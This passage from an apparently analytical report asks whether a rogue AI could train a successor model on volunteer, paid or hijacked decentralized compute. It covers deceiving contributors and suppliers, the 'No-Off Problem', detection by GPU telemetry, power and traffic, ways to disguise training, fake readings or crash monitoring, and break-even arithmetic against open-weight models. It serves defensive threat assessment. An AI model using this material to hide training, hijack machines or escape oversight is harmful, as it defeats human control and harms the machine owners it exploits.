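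The 100-day figure assumes that the network holds its record speed throughout. In late March it was half as fast, and *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes even that speed as a temporary peak. The paper counts more than two million devices in March, 1.4 million of them ordinary processors. The devices averaged about 0.6 trillion FLOP/s each, so nearly 700 were needed to match one H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed.

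Folding@home's volunteers work on separate jobs, so even a brief contribution is useful. If a computer misses its deadline, the project's servers give the same piece of the simulation to another volunteer. Between 2007 and 2012, more than 15 million PlayStation 3 users contributed over 100 million hours, an average of about seven hours each. A newcomer to Pluralis-8B needed about eight hours to catch up, so the average console user would have left before contributing anything.

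Memory errors could also spread further in training than in a simulation. In 2010, tests on more than 20,000 of the network's machines found such errors in two-thirds of their graphics cards. An error might spoil one piece of a simulation, but in training it could reach every replica at the next synchronization.

The record may understate in one respect what the same machines could do, because Long describes the operations as full precision, and many graphics cards perform the 16-bit arithmetic common in training much faster.

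As a rough estimate, if two million devices formed 10,000 replicas of 200 devices each and kept up the record speed for 100 days, they would do the equivalent of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a single site, after applying Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 replicas. Extending the trend in Rahman's simulator instead gives about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These totals are three to seven times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, but they ignore slow uploads, limited memory and devices dropping out, which could easily cause the biggest losses for machines this weak.

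### Who has joined training runs?

Training projects have attracted far fewer people. Long describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Diskin and colleagues, in which volunteers trained a language model with 72.5 million parameters on consumer hardware in 22 days. A server with eight V100s, an older Nvidia datacenter chip, would have needed more than three months. However, the model was about a thousandth the size of Covenant-72B, and the organizers admitted only approved participants.

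Pluralis-8B attracted more applicants than it could use, and admitted machines from only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join. If each of the 612 had supplied one machine as fast as the average contributor's, their combined rated speed would have been about that of 180 H100s. In 90 days at 22 percent of peak, as in the actual run, they would have performed about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, two-thirds of Covenant-72B's total. The real figure would be lower, because some applicants' machines probably failed the hardware checks. An unknown organizer might also attract fewer applicants than Pluralis-8B, which was a known company's experiment.

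Participants in Covenant-72B supplied much more powerful hardware and earned cryptocurrency for it. Lidin and colleagues call their figure of 70 participants a lower bound because they counted registered identities, which can pass from one participant to another. But one person can also hold several identities, so the number of people could be smaller than 70.

### How Gauntlet sets the rewards

Covenant AI's payment system, Gauntlet, comes from an earlier run that trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, write that anyone with an internet connection could contribute to it without approval or identification. The validator's before-and-after test of each update gives a score:

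score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

L measures the model's errors on a sample of text D, θ is the current weights, and Δ is the peer's update. β sets the size of the step the validator takes in the direction of the update. The step is small because one peer's update is noisy and a large step is more likely to make the model worse. A positive score means the errors decreased.

These scores vary too much from round to round to set payments directly, and in the first run the validator could test only five peers per round. It therefore ranks the peers it tests against one another and gives each a long-term rating, much as online games rate their players.

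A second number, μ, tracks whether a peer trains on the text assigned to it. μ moves towards +1 when the peer's update improves the model more on that text than on a random sample, and towards −1 when it improves it less. μ should stay above zero for a peer that trains on its assigned text and hover around zero for one that copies another peer's update instead. Quick checks also catch updates that arrive late, have the wrong format or come from an outdated copy of the model. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its value.

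A peer's overall score is its rating times μ. The system subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares the results, and divides the reward in proportion to the squares. If three peers score 1, 2 and 4, the differences are 0, 1 and 3, and the squares are 0, 1 and 9. The peers receive 0, 10 and 90 percent of the reward.

Lidin and colleagues chose this formula to favor a few strong peers over many weak ones, so that someone with ten GPUs would produce one excellent update rather than ten mediocre ones. The incentive seems to have worked. In the first half of the run, the model improved faster than in a conventional comparison run, which suggests that peers processed more text than the standard program required or tuned their settings. But this scheme offers little to a volunteer with one gaming GPU.

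### Volunteering or renting?

Contributors to Covenant-72B were paid in tokens, so taking part was more like renting out hardware than volunteering. Folding@home, by contrast, rewards its volunteers with points, which cost it almost nothing. At SemiAnalysis's April 2026 price of $3.68 an hour for a B200, renting the eight that each Covenant-72B peer needed would cost about $64,000 over the three-month run. A contributor who rented them would lose money unless the tokens were worth more than that, and one who already owned them would give up the income from renting them to someone else. An average of 24.4 peers were active in each round, which brings the total to about $1.6 million.

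A rogue AI with $1.6 million would do better to rent the same chips in one datacenter. A paid network would be useful mainly if datacenter companies refused to do business with the AI, since contributors might ask fewer questions.

A rogue AI might not need money in advance to pay contributors. Covenant AI used a blockchain called Bittensor, whose protocol pays the rewards in tokens, though these are worth only what buyers will pay. Long proposes giving contributors tradable rights to use the finished model, in proportion to the computing they supply. A rogue AI could promise such rights without any money, but contributors would have to believe the model would be worth using.

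Payment can attract far more computing than goodwill. According to Long, Bitcoin mining used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times what the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw. Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train models, so the world's stock of AI chips is a better guide to what a paid network could recruit. Epoch AI estimated that stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and thought that much of it could be idle for long periods. Ten thousand H100s would be only 0.06 percent of the total, but renting them for 90 days at the October 2026 rate of $2.74 an hour each would cost about $59 million. A rogue AI would probably run out of money before it had recruited all the willing owners.

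### Who would have to be deceived?

Volunteers have to believe in a project's purpose. For most of Folding@home's history, its main program was proprietary, so volunteers could not read the code and had to trust the researchers behind it. A rogue AI would have to build similar trust or exploit someone else's reputation. Paid contributors mainly have to believe they will get their money. People spent billions of dollars on Bitcoin mining machines even though its inventor published under a pseudonym.

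Suppliers and investors would be harder to deceive, because they deal with the organizer directly. Pluralis-8B depended on 44 of the company's own machines and on commercial storage, and someone had to sign up and pay for them. Investors might want to meet the founders or see company records. Such checks can fail. Charles Parks deceived two cloud providers for about eight months. But Parks was a real person, and it is unclear how long an AI could keep up a similar deception.

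Public code and dashboards would show outsiders that someone was training a model, how large it was and how quickly it was improving, but not who was in charge or what the model was for. Pluralis publishes its code, and Avraham and colleagues describe a dashboard that shows the training loss, the model's benchmark scores, and the number and location of the machines. Pluralis vets its contributors' machines, but contributors have no equivalent way to check the organizer.

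Volunteers might learn more by testing the model. Every peer in Covenant-72B held a full copy, so any of them could have tested it for dangerous abilities. A rogue AI that used this design would give its successor to dozens of strangers. In Pluralis-8B, each contributor held a single stage, and only the organizer could have assembled the complete model. That design would suit a rogue AI better, because contributors could not examine the model they were helping to train.

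### The No-Off Problem

Exposing the organizer might not end the project. Nobody can unilaterally halt a model that many independent participants train and run together, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem." A few people can cut the power to a datacenter, but a decentralized network can keep running the model as long as the remaining machines have enough memory to hold it, so the participants would all have to withdraw at about the same time. If they earn money from the model, they have a reason to stay and newcomers have a reason to join. A model that can influence people might also recruit more participants, and Long points out that this would not require self-awareness.

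Training a model is easier to stop than running a finished one. Pluralis-8B took more than a day to recover from one mass departure, whereas a small group of machines could keep a finished model running. The existing runs had organizers who could stop them. Pluralis ended its run early, and the contributors could not have continued without the first and last stages. In Gauntlet's first version, the validator with the most tokens at stake determined which peers counted and where newcomers got their copy of the model. Avraham and colleagues hope to remove the need for central coordination, and Lidin and colleagues say later versions could decentralize the validator's role. The No-Off Problem is therefore mainly a concern about future networks.

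Better protection against cheating would make a dangerous training run harder to stop. Long suggests that outsiders could stop such a run by repeatedly joining it and submitting bad updates. This would be expensive but possible if the network only spot-checks the work and confiscates a deposit from anyone it catches. If the network can verify all the work with little extra computation, the tactic fails, and physically disrupting communications may be the only option left. Gauntlet offers some protection, but Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some malicious peers.

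Long nevertheless argues that decentralized training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. He thinks shared ownership would ease the race between companies and prevent a few of them from controlling the best models, and that public training data and methods would make it hard to build in harmful behavior secretly. He also wants networks in which nobody can extract the full weights, so that removing the model's safeguards would require the other participants' agreement.

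Long works at Pluralis, which builds such systems, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though he also calls the No-Off Problem the approach's most significant long-term risk. His argument about competition depends on networks gathering more computing power than any company, but in late 2025 the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train frontier models. His argument about safeguards assumes that honest people govern the network. If a rogue AI controlled it, inaccessible weights would also prevent outside researchers from examining the model.

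Openness about training is also a weaker safeguard than Long suggests. He claims it would eliminate the risk of hidden dangerous behavior, including behavior that nobody intended. Knowing what text a model learned from can help researchers look for such behavior, but it is not enough to predict everything the model will do.

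## Would owners, cloud providers or networks notice?

Unlike volunteers, the owners of hijacked machines would not know that their computers were training a model. The owner, the cloud provider and the network operator would each see different signs of the training. Cryptojacking is only a partial guide to what they would notice, because mining and training use a computer differently.

### The owner

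A home computer that trains a model runs hot, and its fans are loud. If training adds 300 watts to a gaming PC's power draw for ten hours a day, it uses an extra 90 kilowatt-hours a month. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds about $15 to the electricity bill, which an owner could easily blame on the weather. The owner is more likely to notice a loud fan running all night in a bedroom.

Training could be less noticeable than mining on the same graphics card, because it may use less electricity and produce less heat. A miner can keep the card busy all the time, while the chips in Pluralis-8B's middle stages spent more than half their time waiting. But most cryptojackers mine Monero on the CPU, which leaves the graphics card free for games. Training needs the graphics card and fills its memory even while the chip is idle, so a game might stutter or fail to start.

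Mining malware can avoid being noticed by stopping when the owner sits down, as the malware in Microsoft's May 2026 report did, and it loses only a few seconds of work. Interruptions set a training run back much further. Avraham and colleagues removed any contributor that failed two out of three consecutive rounds of averaging, and the rounds were about 19 minutes apart. A machine that stopped training for an hour while its owner played a game would therefore be removed, and under Pluralis's rules it would then need about eight hours to catch up. A rogue AI would have to choose between disturbing the owner and losing the machine's contribution for those hours.

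Conficker's long infections suggest that many owners would still do nothing. But owners are more likely to take a computer to a repair shop or reinstall its operating system if it is slow, loud and bad at running games. Either can end the infection, even if nobody finds out what the computer was doing.

### The cloud customer and the provider

The clearest sign of a hijacked cloud account is the bill. One server with eight H100s costs about $1,100 a day at Amazon's price, so running it for a month would raise a typical $3,000 monthly bill about twelvefold. A cryptojacker can use many small, cheap machines and raise each victim's bill only slightly, but a training run needs expensive chips in large groups, so the cost falls on fewer accounts.

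The customer may not look at the bill until the end of the month. According to Security Magazine, illicit cryptocurrency mining in the cloud often goes undetected until costs spike or the owner's own programs run short of capacity. Staff may not realize that a new job is unauthorized even when it takes 90 percent of a machine's processor or GPU for days. If thieves take over a cluster that the owner pays for at a fixed price, the bill does not change. The only sign is that the owner's work runs slowly or waits longer for a free chip, which is common on a busy cluster.

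The cloud provider can notice sooner than the account's owner because it sees the request for machines before the owner sees the bill. It is unusual for an account that has hosted a website for years to suddenly ask for GPU servers. Because GPUs are scarce, a thief may take them wherever they are available, including in regions the account has never used, which makes the activity look more suspicious. But legitimate customers do the same when they start an AI project, so the provider has to ask what the machines are for. Charles Parks answered such questions well enough to continue for about eight months.

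In at least two of the known cases, the cloud company noticed before its customer did: Microsoft in the USAID case and Alibaba Cloud in the ROME case. This may happen less often than the known cases suggest, because a customer who finds and deletes a strange server has little reason to tell anyone.

### Is the chip training a model?

A provider could also monitor its chips' behavior. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses only nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The researchers took each reading once a second and never looked at the program or its data. Training stands out from inference because it adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

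The pair collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as rendering, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They used the readings to build a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. It correctly classified 98.2 percent of the test cases as training or not training. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training cases and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others.

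Most machines are not secretly training anything, so even that low false-positive rate would make most alarms false. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 machines that should not be training, and thieves are training models on ten of them. The detector would find nearly all ten and also raise about 306 false alarms, so only one alarm in 32 would be real. Checking again would help little if the same legitimate programs kept setting off the detector. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a provider can set a stricter threshold but will then miss more training.

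The detector is also less reliable on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on one type of datacenter chip and tested on another, it stayed above 90 percent accuracy. Versions trained on a single consumer card did worse on other consumer cards and often scored below 50 percent on datacenter chips. The detector did very well on ordinary runs when its training data included the same type of card, so the remedy is to collect examples from more types. But home computers contain dozens of card models, and the study covered only three consumer cards.

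Nearly half of the training runs were attempts to disguise training as something else. The researchers grouped the disguises into 20 families and tested the detector on each family without having trained it on examples from that family. Average accuracy was 92.2 percent, but it fell below 90 percent for five families and to about 43 percent for the hardest.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a single H200's power from outside the chip by clamping a current probe around its power cables. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector first decides whether the chip is doing AI work, then whether that work is training or inference. It was right 97 percent of the time on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training is a brief drop in power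 during the optimizer's update of the weights, when the chip mostly waits for its memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training disguised by four methods. When tested on each method after learning from the other three, the detector caught at least 99 percent of the training under three methods and between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in power raised detection under the fourth method to at least 98 percent. They set the rule so that it never flagged their recordings of genuine inference or non-AI work, so the results don't show how often it would raise false alarms on other hardware. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

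Neither study tested unauthorized training. The researchers ran every program themselves, and they assumed the adversary was a customer hiding from a cloud provider or an owner hiding from a regulator. Nobody appears to have tested a detector on a victim's machine that an intruder was using to train a model. A provider can use a detector to find out that a chip is training a model, but not whether the account's owner agreed to it. Any training is suspicious on a web-hosting account, but on an AI company's account, unauthorized training looks like the company's own.

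The studies also did not cover training split across the internet, which may look different. All of Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings contained at least one complete optimizer update. Pluralis-8B updated about once a minute, and its workers ran the optimizer on the CPU, so a five-second recording of the GPU would probably miss the feature that helped most. Longer recordings might pick up other signs, such as constant switching between computing and waiting for data. This would be fairly easy to test on volunteers' machines.

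Detectors built to find cryptocurrency mining will not necessarily catch AI training. Rahman and Tajdari describe a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues used a computer's hardware counters to look for hidden mining. In Rahman and Tajdari's own data, mining is one of the activities their detector learned to classify as not training. A chip's readings can evidently distinguish the two, so a mining detector might ignore a training run.

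### What the network carries

Training and mining differ most in their traffic. A miner receives a puzzle and occasionally sends back an answer. If it exchanged a kilobyte every ten seconds, it would exchange less than 9 megabytes a day.

At the pace of the actual run, a contributor to Pluralis-8B uploaded just over 200 gigabytes a day by our arithmetic, about 24,000 times as much as the miner in the example. Intermediate results made up 194 gigabytes of this, at about 18 megabits per second. Averaging added about 14 gigabytes, at 1,450 megabits every 19 minutes. At the faster pace that Pluralis used for planning, the total would be about 450 gigabytes a day.

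A busy household would upload about 18 gigabytes in a day if two people each spent three hours on video calls at 3 megabits per second and their phones backed up a total of 10 gigabytes of photos and videos. The training node would upload more than ten times as much every day. It would also download at least as much as it uploaded, so a one-terabyte monthly data cap would last about two and a half days.

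Some decentralized training is less conspicuous. The table applies the same kind of calculation to other runs, assuming each machine works all day.

| Machine | Upload per day | Download per day |
|---|---|---|
| Miner in the example | 0.009 GB | 0.009 GB |
| Mac generating attempts in Pluralis's reinforcement learning run | About 0.1 GB | About 50 GB |
| Pluralis-8B contributor with one graphics card | About 210 GB | At least 210 GB |
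| Covenant-72B peer with eight B200s | About 135 GB | About 2,200 GB |

The upload estimate for the Mac includes only the text of its attempts, at four bytes per token, and the download is the stream of updated weights. To an internet provider, this traffic would look much like that of a home where someone streams video all day. Traffic volume is therefore a good signal of pretraining in homes, but it is a poor way to detect the inference part of reinforcement learning, which suits home computers best.

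Rahman doubts that monitoring traffic would expose even pretraining. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an operator can see only how much data moves and where it goes. In his scenarios, each site holds the equivalent of up to 16 H100s, and a run can exceed 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic per site. The average American home connection can carry more than that, so the trainer could vary the traffic pattern without slowing the training. He concludes that the trainer appears to have the advantage, but calls for more research.

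His argument is strong for the case he considers, in which a developer owns the sites and hides them from a regulator. Nobody else at those sites would complain about a slow connection, and the developer could pay for a faster one. A rogue AI couldn't upgrade its victims' connections. The comparison with home connections also uses their maximum speed, which few households come near for a whole day. Uploading at 40 megabits per second all day would send about 430 gigabytes and take up 70 percent of the average American upload speed, so the family would probably notice before the internet provider did.

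Rahman's conclusion holds up better for hijacked servers. The median contributor node in Pluralis-8B could download at 703 megabits per second, so 18 megabits per second was less than 3 percent of its capacity. Avraham and colleagues found that nodes with faster connections used a smaller share of their bandwidth. A server that sends 200 gigabytes a day may just be popular, and the traffic wouldn't disrupt its owner's video calls as it could on a home connection.

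The timing of traffic could reveal more than its volume. In Pluralis-8B, a node's traffic spiked at every round of averaging, and all the machines in a stage averaged at the same time. A single spike looks like a backup, but dozens of homes sending a burst to the same few addresses every 19 minutes would be much harder to explain. However, a network operator would have to serve enough of those homes to see the pattern, and a rogue AI's machines would probably be spread over many operators. Nobody seems to have tried to detect training this way.

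Network operators already use traffic destinations as a signal. Miners usually report to a mining pool, as PoeLLM's early victims did, but Lumen instead came across the botnet while investigating a flaw in unrelated software, according to Help Net Security. In early June 2026, an infected machine had contacted one of the botnet's control servers and soon began scanning for new victims. The campaign's first traces date from 13 April, about seven weeks earlier.

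A training run doesn't use a public mining pool that could reveal it, but it needs far more coordination than mining does. Pluralis-8B needed hundreds of coordinating programs, and computers trying to join sent its admission service 3.3 million requests. A rogue AI would need something similar, and a network operator that found one of the coordinating machines could look up which other machines had contacted it. Cutting those machines off is harder. Tom's Hardware reported that Lumen blocked all traffic to and from PoeLLM's control servers, but that three of the 12 were still active when Lumen published its findings.

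### Measuring from outside the machine

Many of these signals come from software on the affected computer, and an intruder may control that software. Gargiulo and Kulp regard this as the main weakness of a chip's own readings, because whoever controls the software can fabricate them. Better detectors would not solve this problem. Rahman and Tajdari likewise say that their results depend on hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

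Attackers could also keep operators from seeing what their GPUs are doing by crashing the monitoring software. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in a program that many operators use to monitor their GPUs. The security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed GPU readings to the public internet, covering over 12,000 GPUs at nearly 300 organizations. Hundreds of these servers had the flaw. Defenders should therefore promptly investigate any gap in the readings as a possible sign of an attack.

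The reliability of the readings depends on what the intruder controls. An intruder who hijacks a cloud customer's account has only that customer's access, so measurements the provider takes underneath the rented machine are still useful. On a home computer or a company's own server, the intruder may control everything that reports on the chip.

Power is the best thing to measure independently, because a chip cannot train without drawing it. For 49 of the workloads, Rahman and Tajdari checked a desktop computer's own power readings against an ordinary smart plug. An owner could do the same, and would have reason to investigate if the computer drew 300 watts more than usual while reporting an idle graphics card. The plug would show that the computer was working hard, but probably not which program was responsible. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector still worked with far fewer samples than they had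 recorded, but even the reduced rate was about 39,000 samples a second, far more than a household plug can take.

Datacenter operators can measure power at each server's supply, where an intruder who controls the software can't change the reading. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would give them more detail, but someone has to install it and protect it from tampering. They tested it on only one chip, so an operator would first have to check whether it works on others. Operators can also compare the power draw with the jobs that customers or staff have scheduled, which requires no classifier and would catch cryptocurrency mining too.

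Traffic should be counted at the router or network switch, with uploads and downloads recorded separately. In a home, a steady upload of tens of gigabytes a day is worth investigating even if the computer lists no program that could be sending it. For cloud accounts, the provider's record of which machines are running, and where, is more reliable than data from the machines themselves.

Defenders also need logs that an intruder cannot alter or erase. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* relays the security firm Group-IB's advice to send logs in real time to a tamper-proof external system. Defenders can then compare a machine's logs with the power it drew and the data it sent, even after the machine has been wiped.

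## When would a self-trained model beat the best downloadable one?

Every month of training gives hardware owners, cloud providers and network operators another chance to notice the run. A rogue AI has a reason to take that risk only if the finished model is better than the best open-weight model it could download on the day the run ends.

### The break-even condition

The condition can be written as an inequality:

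N × r × a × T × η > C ÷ s

The left side is the useful computation the rogue AI gets from its machines. N is the number of machines, r is the FLOP/s each one delivers while training, a is the share of the time each machine is available, and T is the length of the run in seconds. η is the efficiency described earlier, which converts distributed computation into the amount that would give the same result at one site.

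The right side is the number of FLOP the rogue AI would need to match the open model. C is the number of FLOP the model's developer spent on training, and s is the rogue AI's skill at training relative to the developer's. At s = 1, the rogue AI needs as many FLOP as the developer used. At s = 2 it needs half as many, and at s = 0.5 it needs twice as many.

Without s, the condition would be misleading, because computation alone is a poor guide to quality. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's scale, which combines many benchmarks. Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released six and a half months earlier, scores 147.4, a tie given the margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 only 5.8 × 10²⁴. It labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, but even if that figure is ten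 times too high, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about a ninth of the computation.

### How many machines would it take?

Pluralis-8B provides a measured value for r. About 105 nodes, each with one chip, delivered about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total. At the average rate per node, one node running continuously for 100 days would perform about 7.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

For each of five models, the table shows our estimate of how many such nodes would match its training in 100 days, assuming equal skill. The fourth column assumes that each machine is available a third of the time and efficiency is 0.3, which together multiply the number of nodes needed by ten. The last column gives the number of H100s that could do the same job in one datacenter, running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

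| Model to match | Training FLOP | Nodes without losses | Machines after losses | H100s at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 650 | 6,500 | 140 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4,500 | 45,000 | 950 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 7,900 | 79,000 | 1,700 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 52,000 | 520,000 | 11,000 |
| Grok 4 (speculative) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 680,000 | 6.8 million | 145,000 |

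According to Rahman, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has the largest published training run of any open model. Grok 4, which cannot be downloaded, is included to show the scale of a frontier run.

These machines are much better than typical home computers. If only one gaming PC in a thousand meets Pluralis's requirements, as estimated earlier, getting the 6,500 machines in the first row would take 6.5 million infected gaming PCs. That is about nine times the number of computers the FBI identified in the Qakbot botnet, and the resulting model would match Covenant-72B. Mid-range gaming cards are more common, but it would take four to 15 of them to match the speed of one average Pluralis node. Matching DeepSeek-V3 would then take 170,000 to 690,000 machines, if anyone could make the model fit on them.

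An efficiency of 0.3 is also optimistic for the larger models. At 16 bytes per parameter, one replica of Llama 3.1-405B would fill 270 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. The 173,000 machines available at any moment would form about 640 replicas, and in Rahman's simulator a run with 625 replicas had an efficiency of 0.15. That lower efficiency would double the fourth column to about a million machines, even before counting the damage from compressing signals along a chain of 270 cards. Pluralis's pipeline had seven stages.

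Datacenter chips come much closer to break-even. The 10,000 H100s that METR's researchers disagreed about could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at one site, six times what Kimi K2.5 took to train. Split into 625 groups of 16, with an efficiency of 0.15, they would do the equivalent of 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Kimi K2.5. Rahman's adjustment for models that are too small for their computation would cut that by another two-thirds. A rogue AI at METR's threshold would be near break-even or below it. The largest thefts on record would have paid for only about 10²⁴ FLOP before any losses.

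One of Rahman's results seems to contradict this, but it allows up to 740 days for training. In his simulator, seven sites with 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips each are enough to match DeepSeek-V3 in that time, but in 100 days the same sites would only match Covenant-72B. He allows the longer period because he is modeling a world in which a treaty has slowed AI development.

### A moving target

The best open model at the start of a run is unlikely to be the best at the end. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026 and those of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April. Kimi K3 followed on 27 July, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The gaps were 83, 98 and 100 days, so a 100-day run would have lasted at least as long as any of them. Several other companies also release such models.

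Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. With a four-month lag, a model trained for 100 days would beat the best downloadable model at the end of the run only if it were better than what the leading companies were selling about three weeks before the run began.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each open model's weights came out after the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released. No open model had overtaken it by 3 December, so the best open model was then 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same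 scores earlier with unreleased models.

The lag is longer for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking and computer-security skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly.

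A longer lag would make open models less impressive, but to match them the rogue AI would still have to repeat the computation that went into them. The lag is mainly evidence that open models have kept moving with the frontier, where Epoch AI put the growth in training computation at fivefold a year. Rahman cites an estimate that better methods also about triple what each FLOP achieves every year. If open models keep up with both trends, the effective computation needed to match them roughly doubles during a 100-day run.

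Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also estimates how long a task, in human working time, open and closed models can complete. Mozilla promotes open-source AI, but it based the estimates on METR's data. The length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At the open models' pace, it would grow by about 80 percent in 100 days.

The decentralized runs have been much further behind. Covenant-72B, the best of them, roughly matched Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took almost nine times as much computation to train as Covenant-72B, and its developer's methods were years ahead of Llama 2's.

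The newest target may also be larger than Kimi K2.5. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, reports that the company trained that earlier model on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. Training it on the same amount of text would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a rogue AI would need about 132,000 machines after losses. More text would raise both figures in proportion.

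Moonshot also claims that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computation as the previous generation did, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. If so, a rogue AI that used the older methods would have an s of 0.4 and need 330,000 machines. It could close part of that gap by studying the technical report and the portion of the training software that Moonshot published with the weights. But none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included a full account of how the developer chose and prepared the training data.

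### Would a longer run help?

Doubling the length of a run halves the number of machines it needs to reach a fixed total. But a run that starts earlier also locks in older methods. Rahman uses a formula by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues to find where the disadvantage outweighs the extra time. Suppose the run has to end on a fixed date and the value of starting later grows at a continuous rate g per year. The result is then proportional to:

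T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when the run lasts T = 1/g years. For AI companies, g combines growth in spending with improvements in chips and methods, so the longest sensible run is about four and a half months.

A rogue AI with a steady supply of infected machines would gain little from rising budgets or new chips. If methods alone improve, at threefold a year, the same formula gives a run of about 11 months. That run would need less than a third as many machines as a 100-day run to perform the same computation. But if the trends above continued, the target would have grown about twelvefold by the end of the run, so the run would be further from break-even.

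### Is there enough text?

The inequality assumes that the rogue AI can find enough text to train on. FineWeb is a public collection of 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 snapshots of the web. Avraham and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational material, which keeps 1.3 trillion tokens. That would have been enough for Covenant-72B, which was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Matching DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion would take almost all of the unfiltered collection.

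Decentralized training makes the text shortage worse because its inefficiency increases the amount of text needed as well as the computation. At an efficiency of 0.3, a run needs more than three times as many FLOP as a run at one site and, if the model stays the same size, more than three times as much text. Matching DeepSeek-V3 would then take about 49 trillion tokens, over three times the size of FineWeb. A larger model could use the extra computation with less text, but it would need more memory than home computers have.

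Rahman acknowledges that his largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. His figures for the 625-site run's total computation and model size imply even more, well over 100 trillion tokens.

A rogue AI could train on the same text several times, though the model would learn less from each pass. It could also use a downloaded model to write new text. Writing a trillion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, an eighth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Chips usually deliver fewer FLOP/s when generating text than when training.

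### If open releases stopped

A ban on open releases, or a decision by companies to keep their best models private, would stop the best downloadable model from improving. But copies of the last good models would survive on many computers, so a rogue AI would benefit from training its own model only if it beat those.

But the rogue AI could then train for longer. Over 740 days, Rahman's limit, it would need about 11,000 machines to match Kimi K2.5, compared with 79,000 over 100 days. A run that started later would need even fewer, because training methods would have improved. Under the treaty Rahman considers, they would improve by only about 50 percent a year, but that would still cut the computation needed by more than half in two years. One of the LessWrong commenters quoted earlier worried about such a slowdown. The rogue AI would have to keep its machines and its copies of the model out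 of defenders' hands for the two years of training, about eight times as long as Covenant-72B took.

In late 2026 there was little sign that open-weight releases would stop. Washington had debated banning open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla, and a major American laboratory had started releasing them again. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes two American releases in one week in October. A few weeks later, China's Moonshot and France's Mistral released models within a week of each other, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. With suppliers in at least three countries, no single government could easily end the supply. A company can change its policy faster than a government can, though. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its models, but Epoch AI lists its flagship Qwen3-Max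 as available only through the company's own service.

### If the rogue AI had better algorithms

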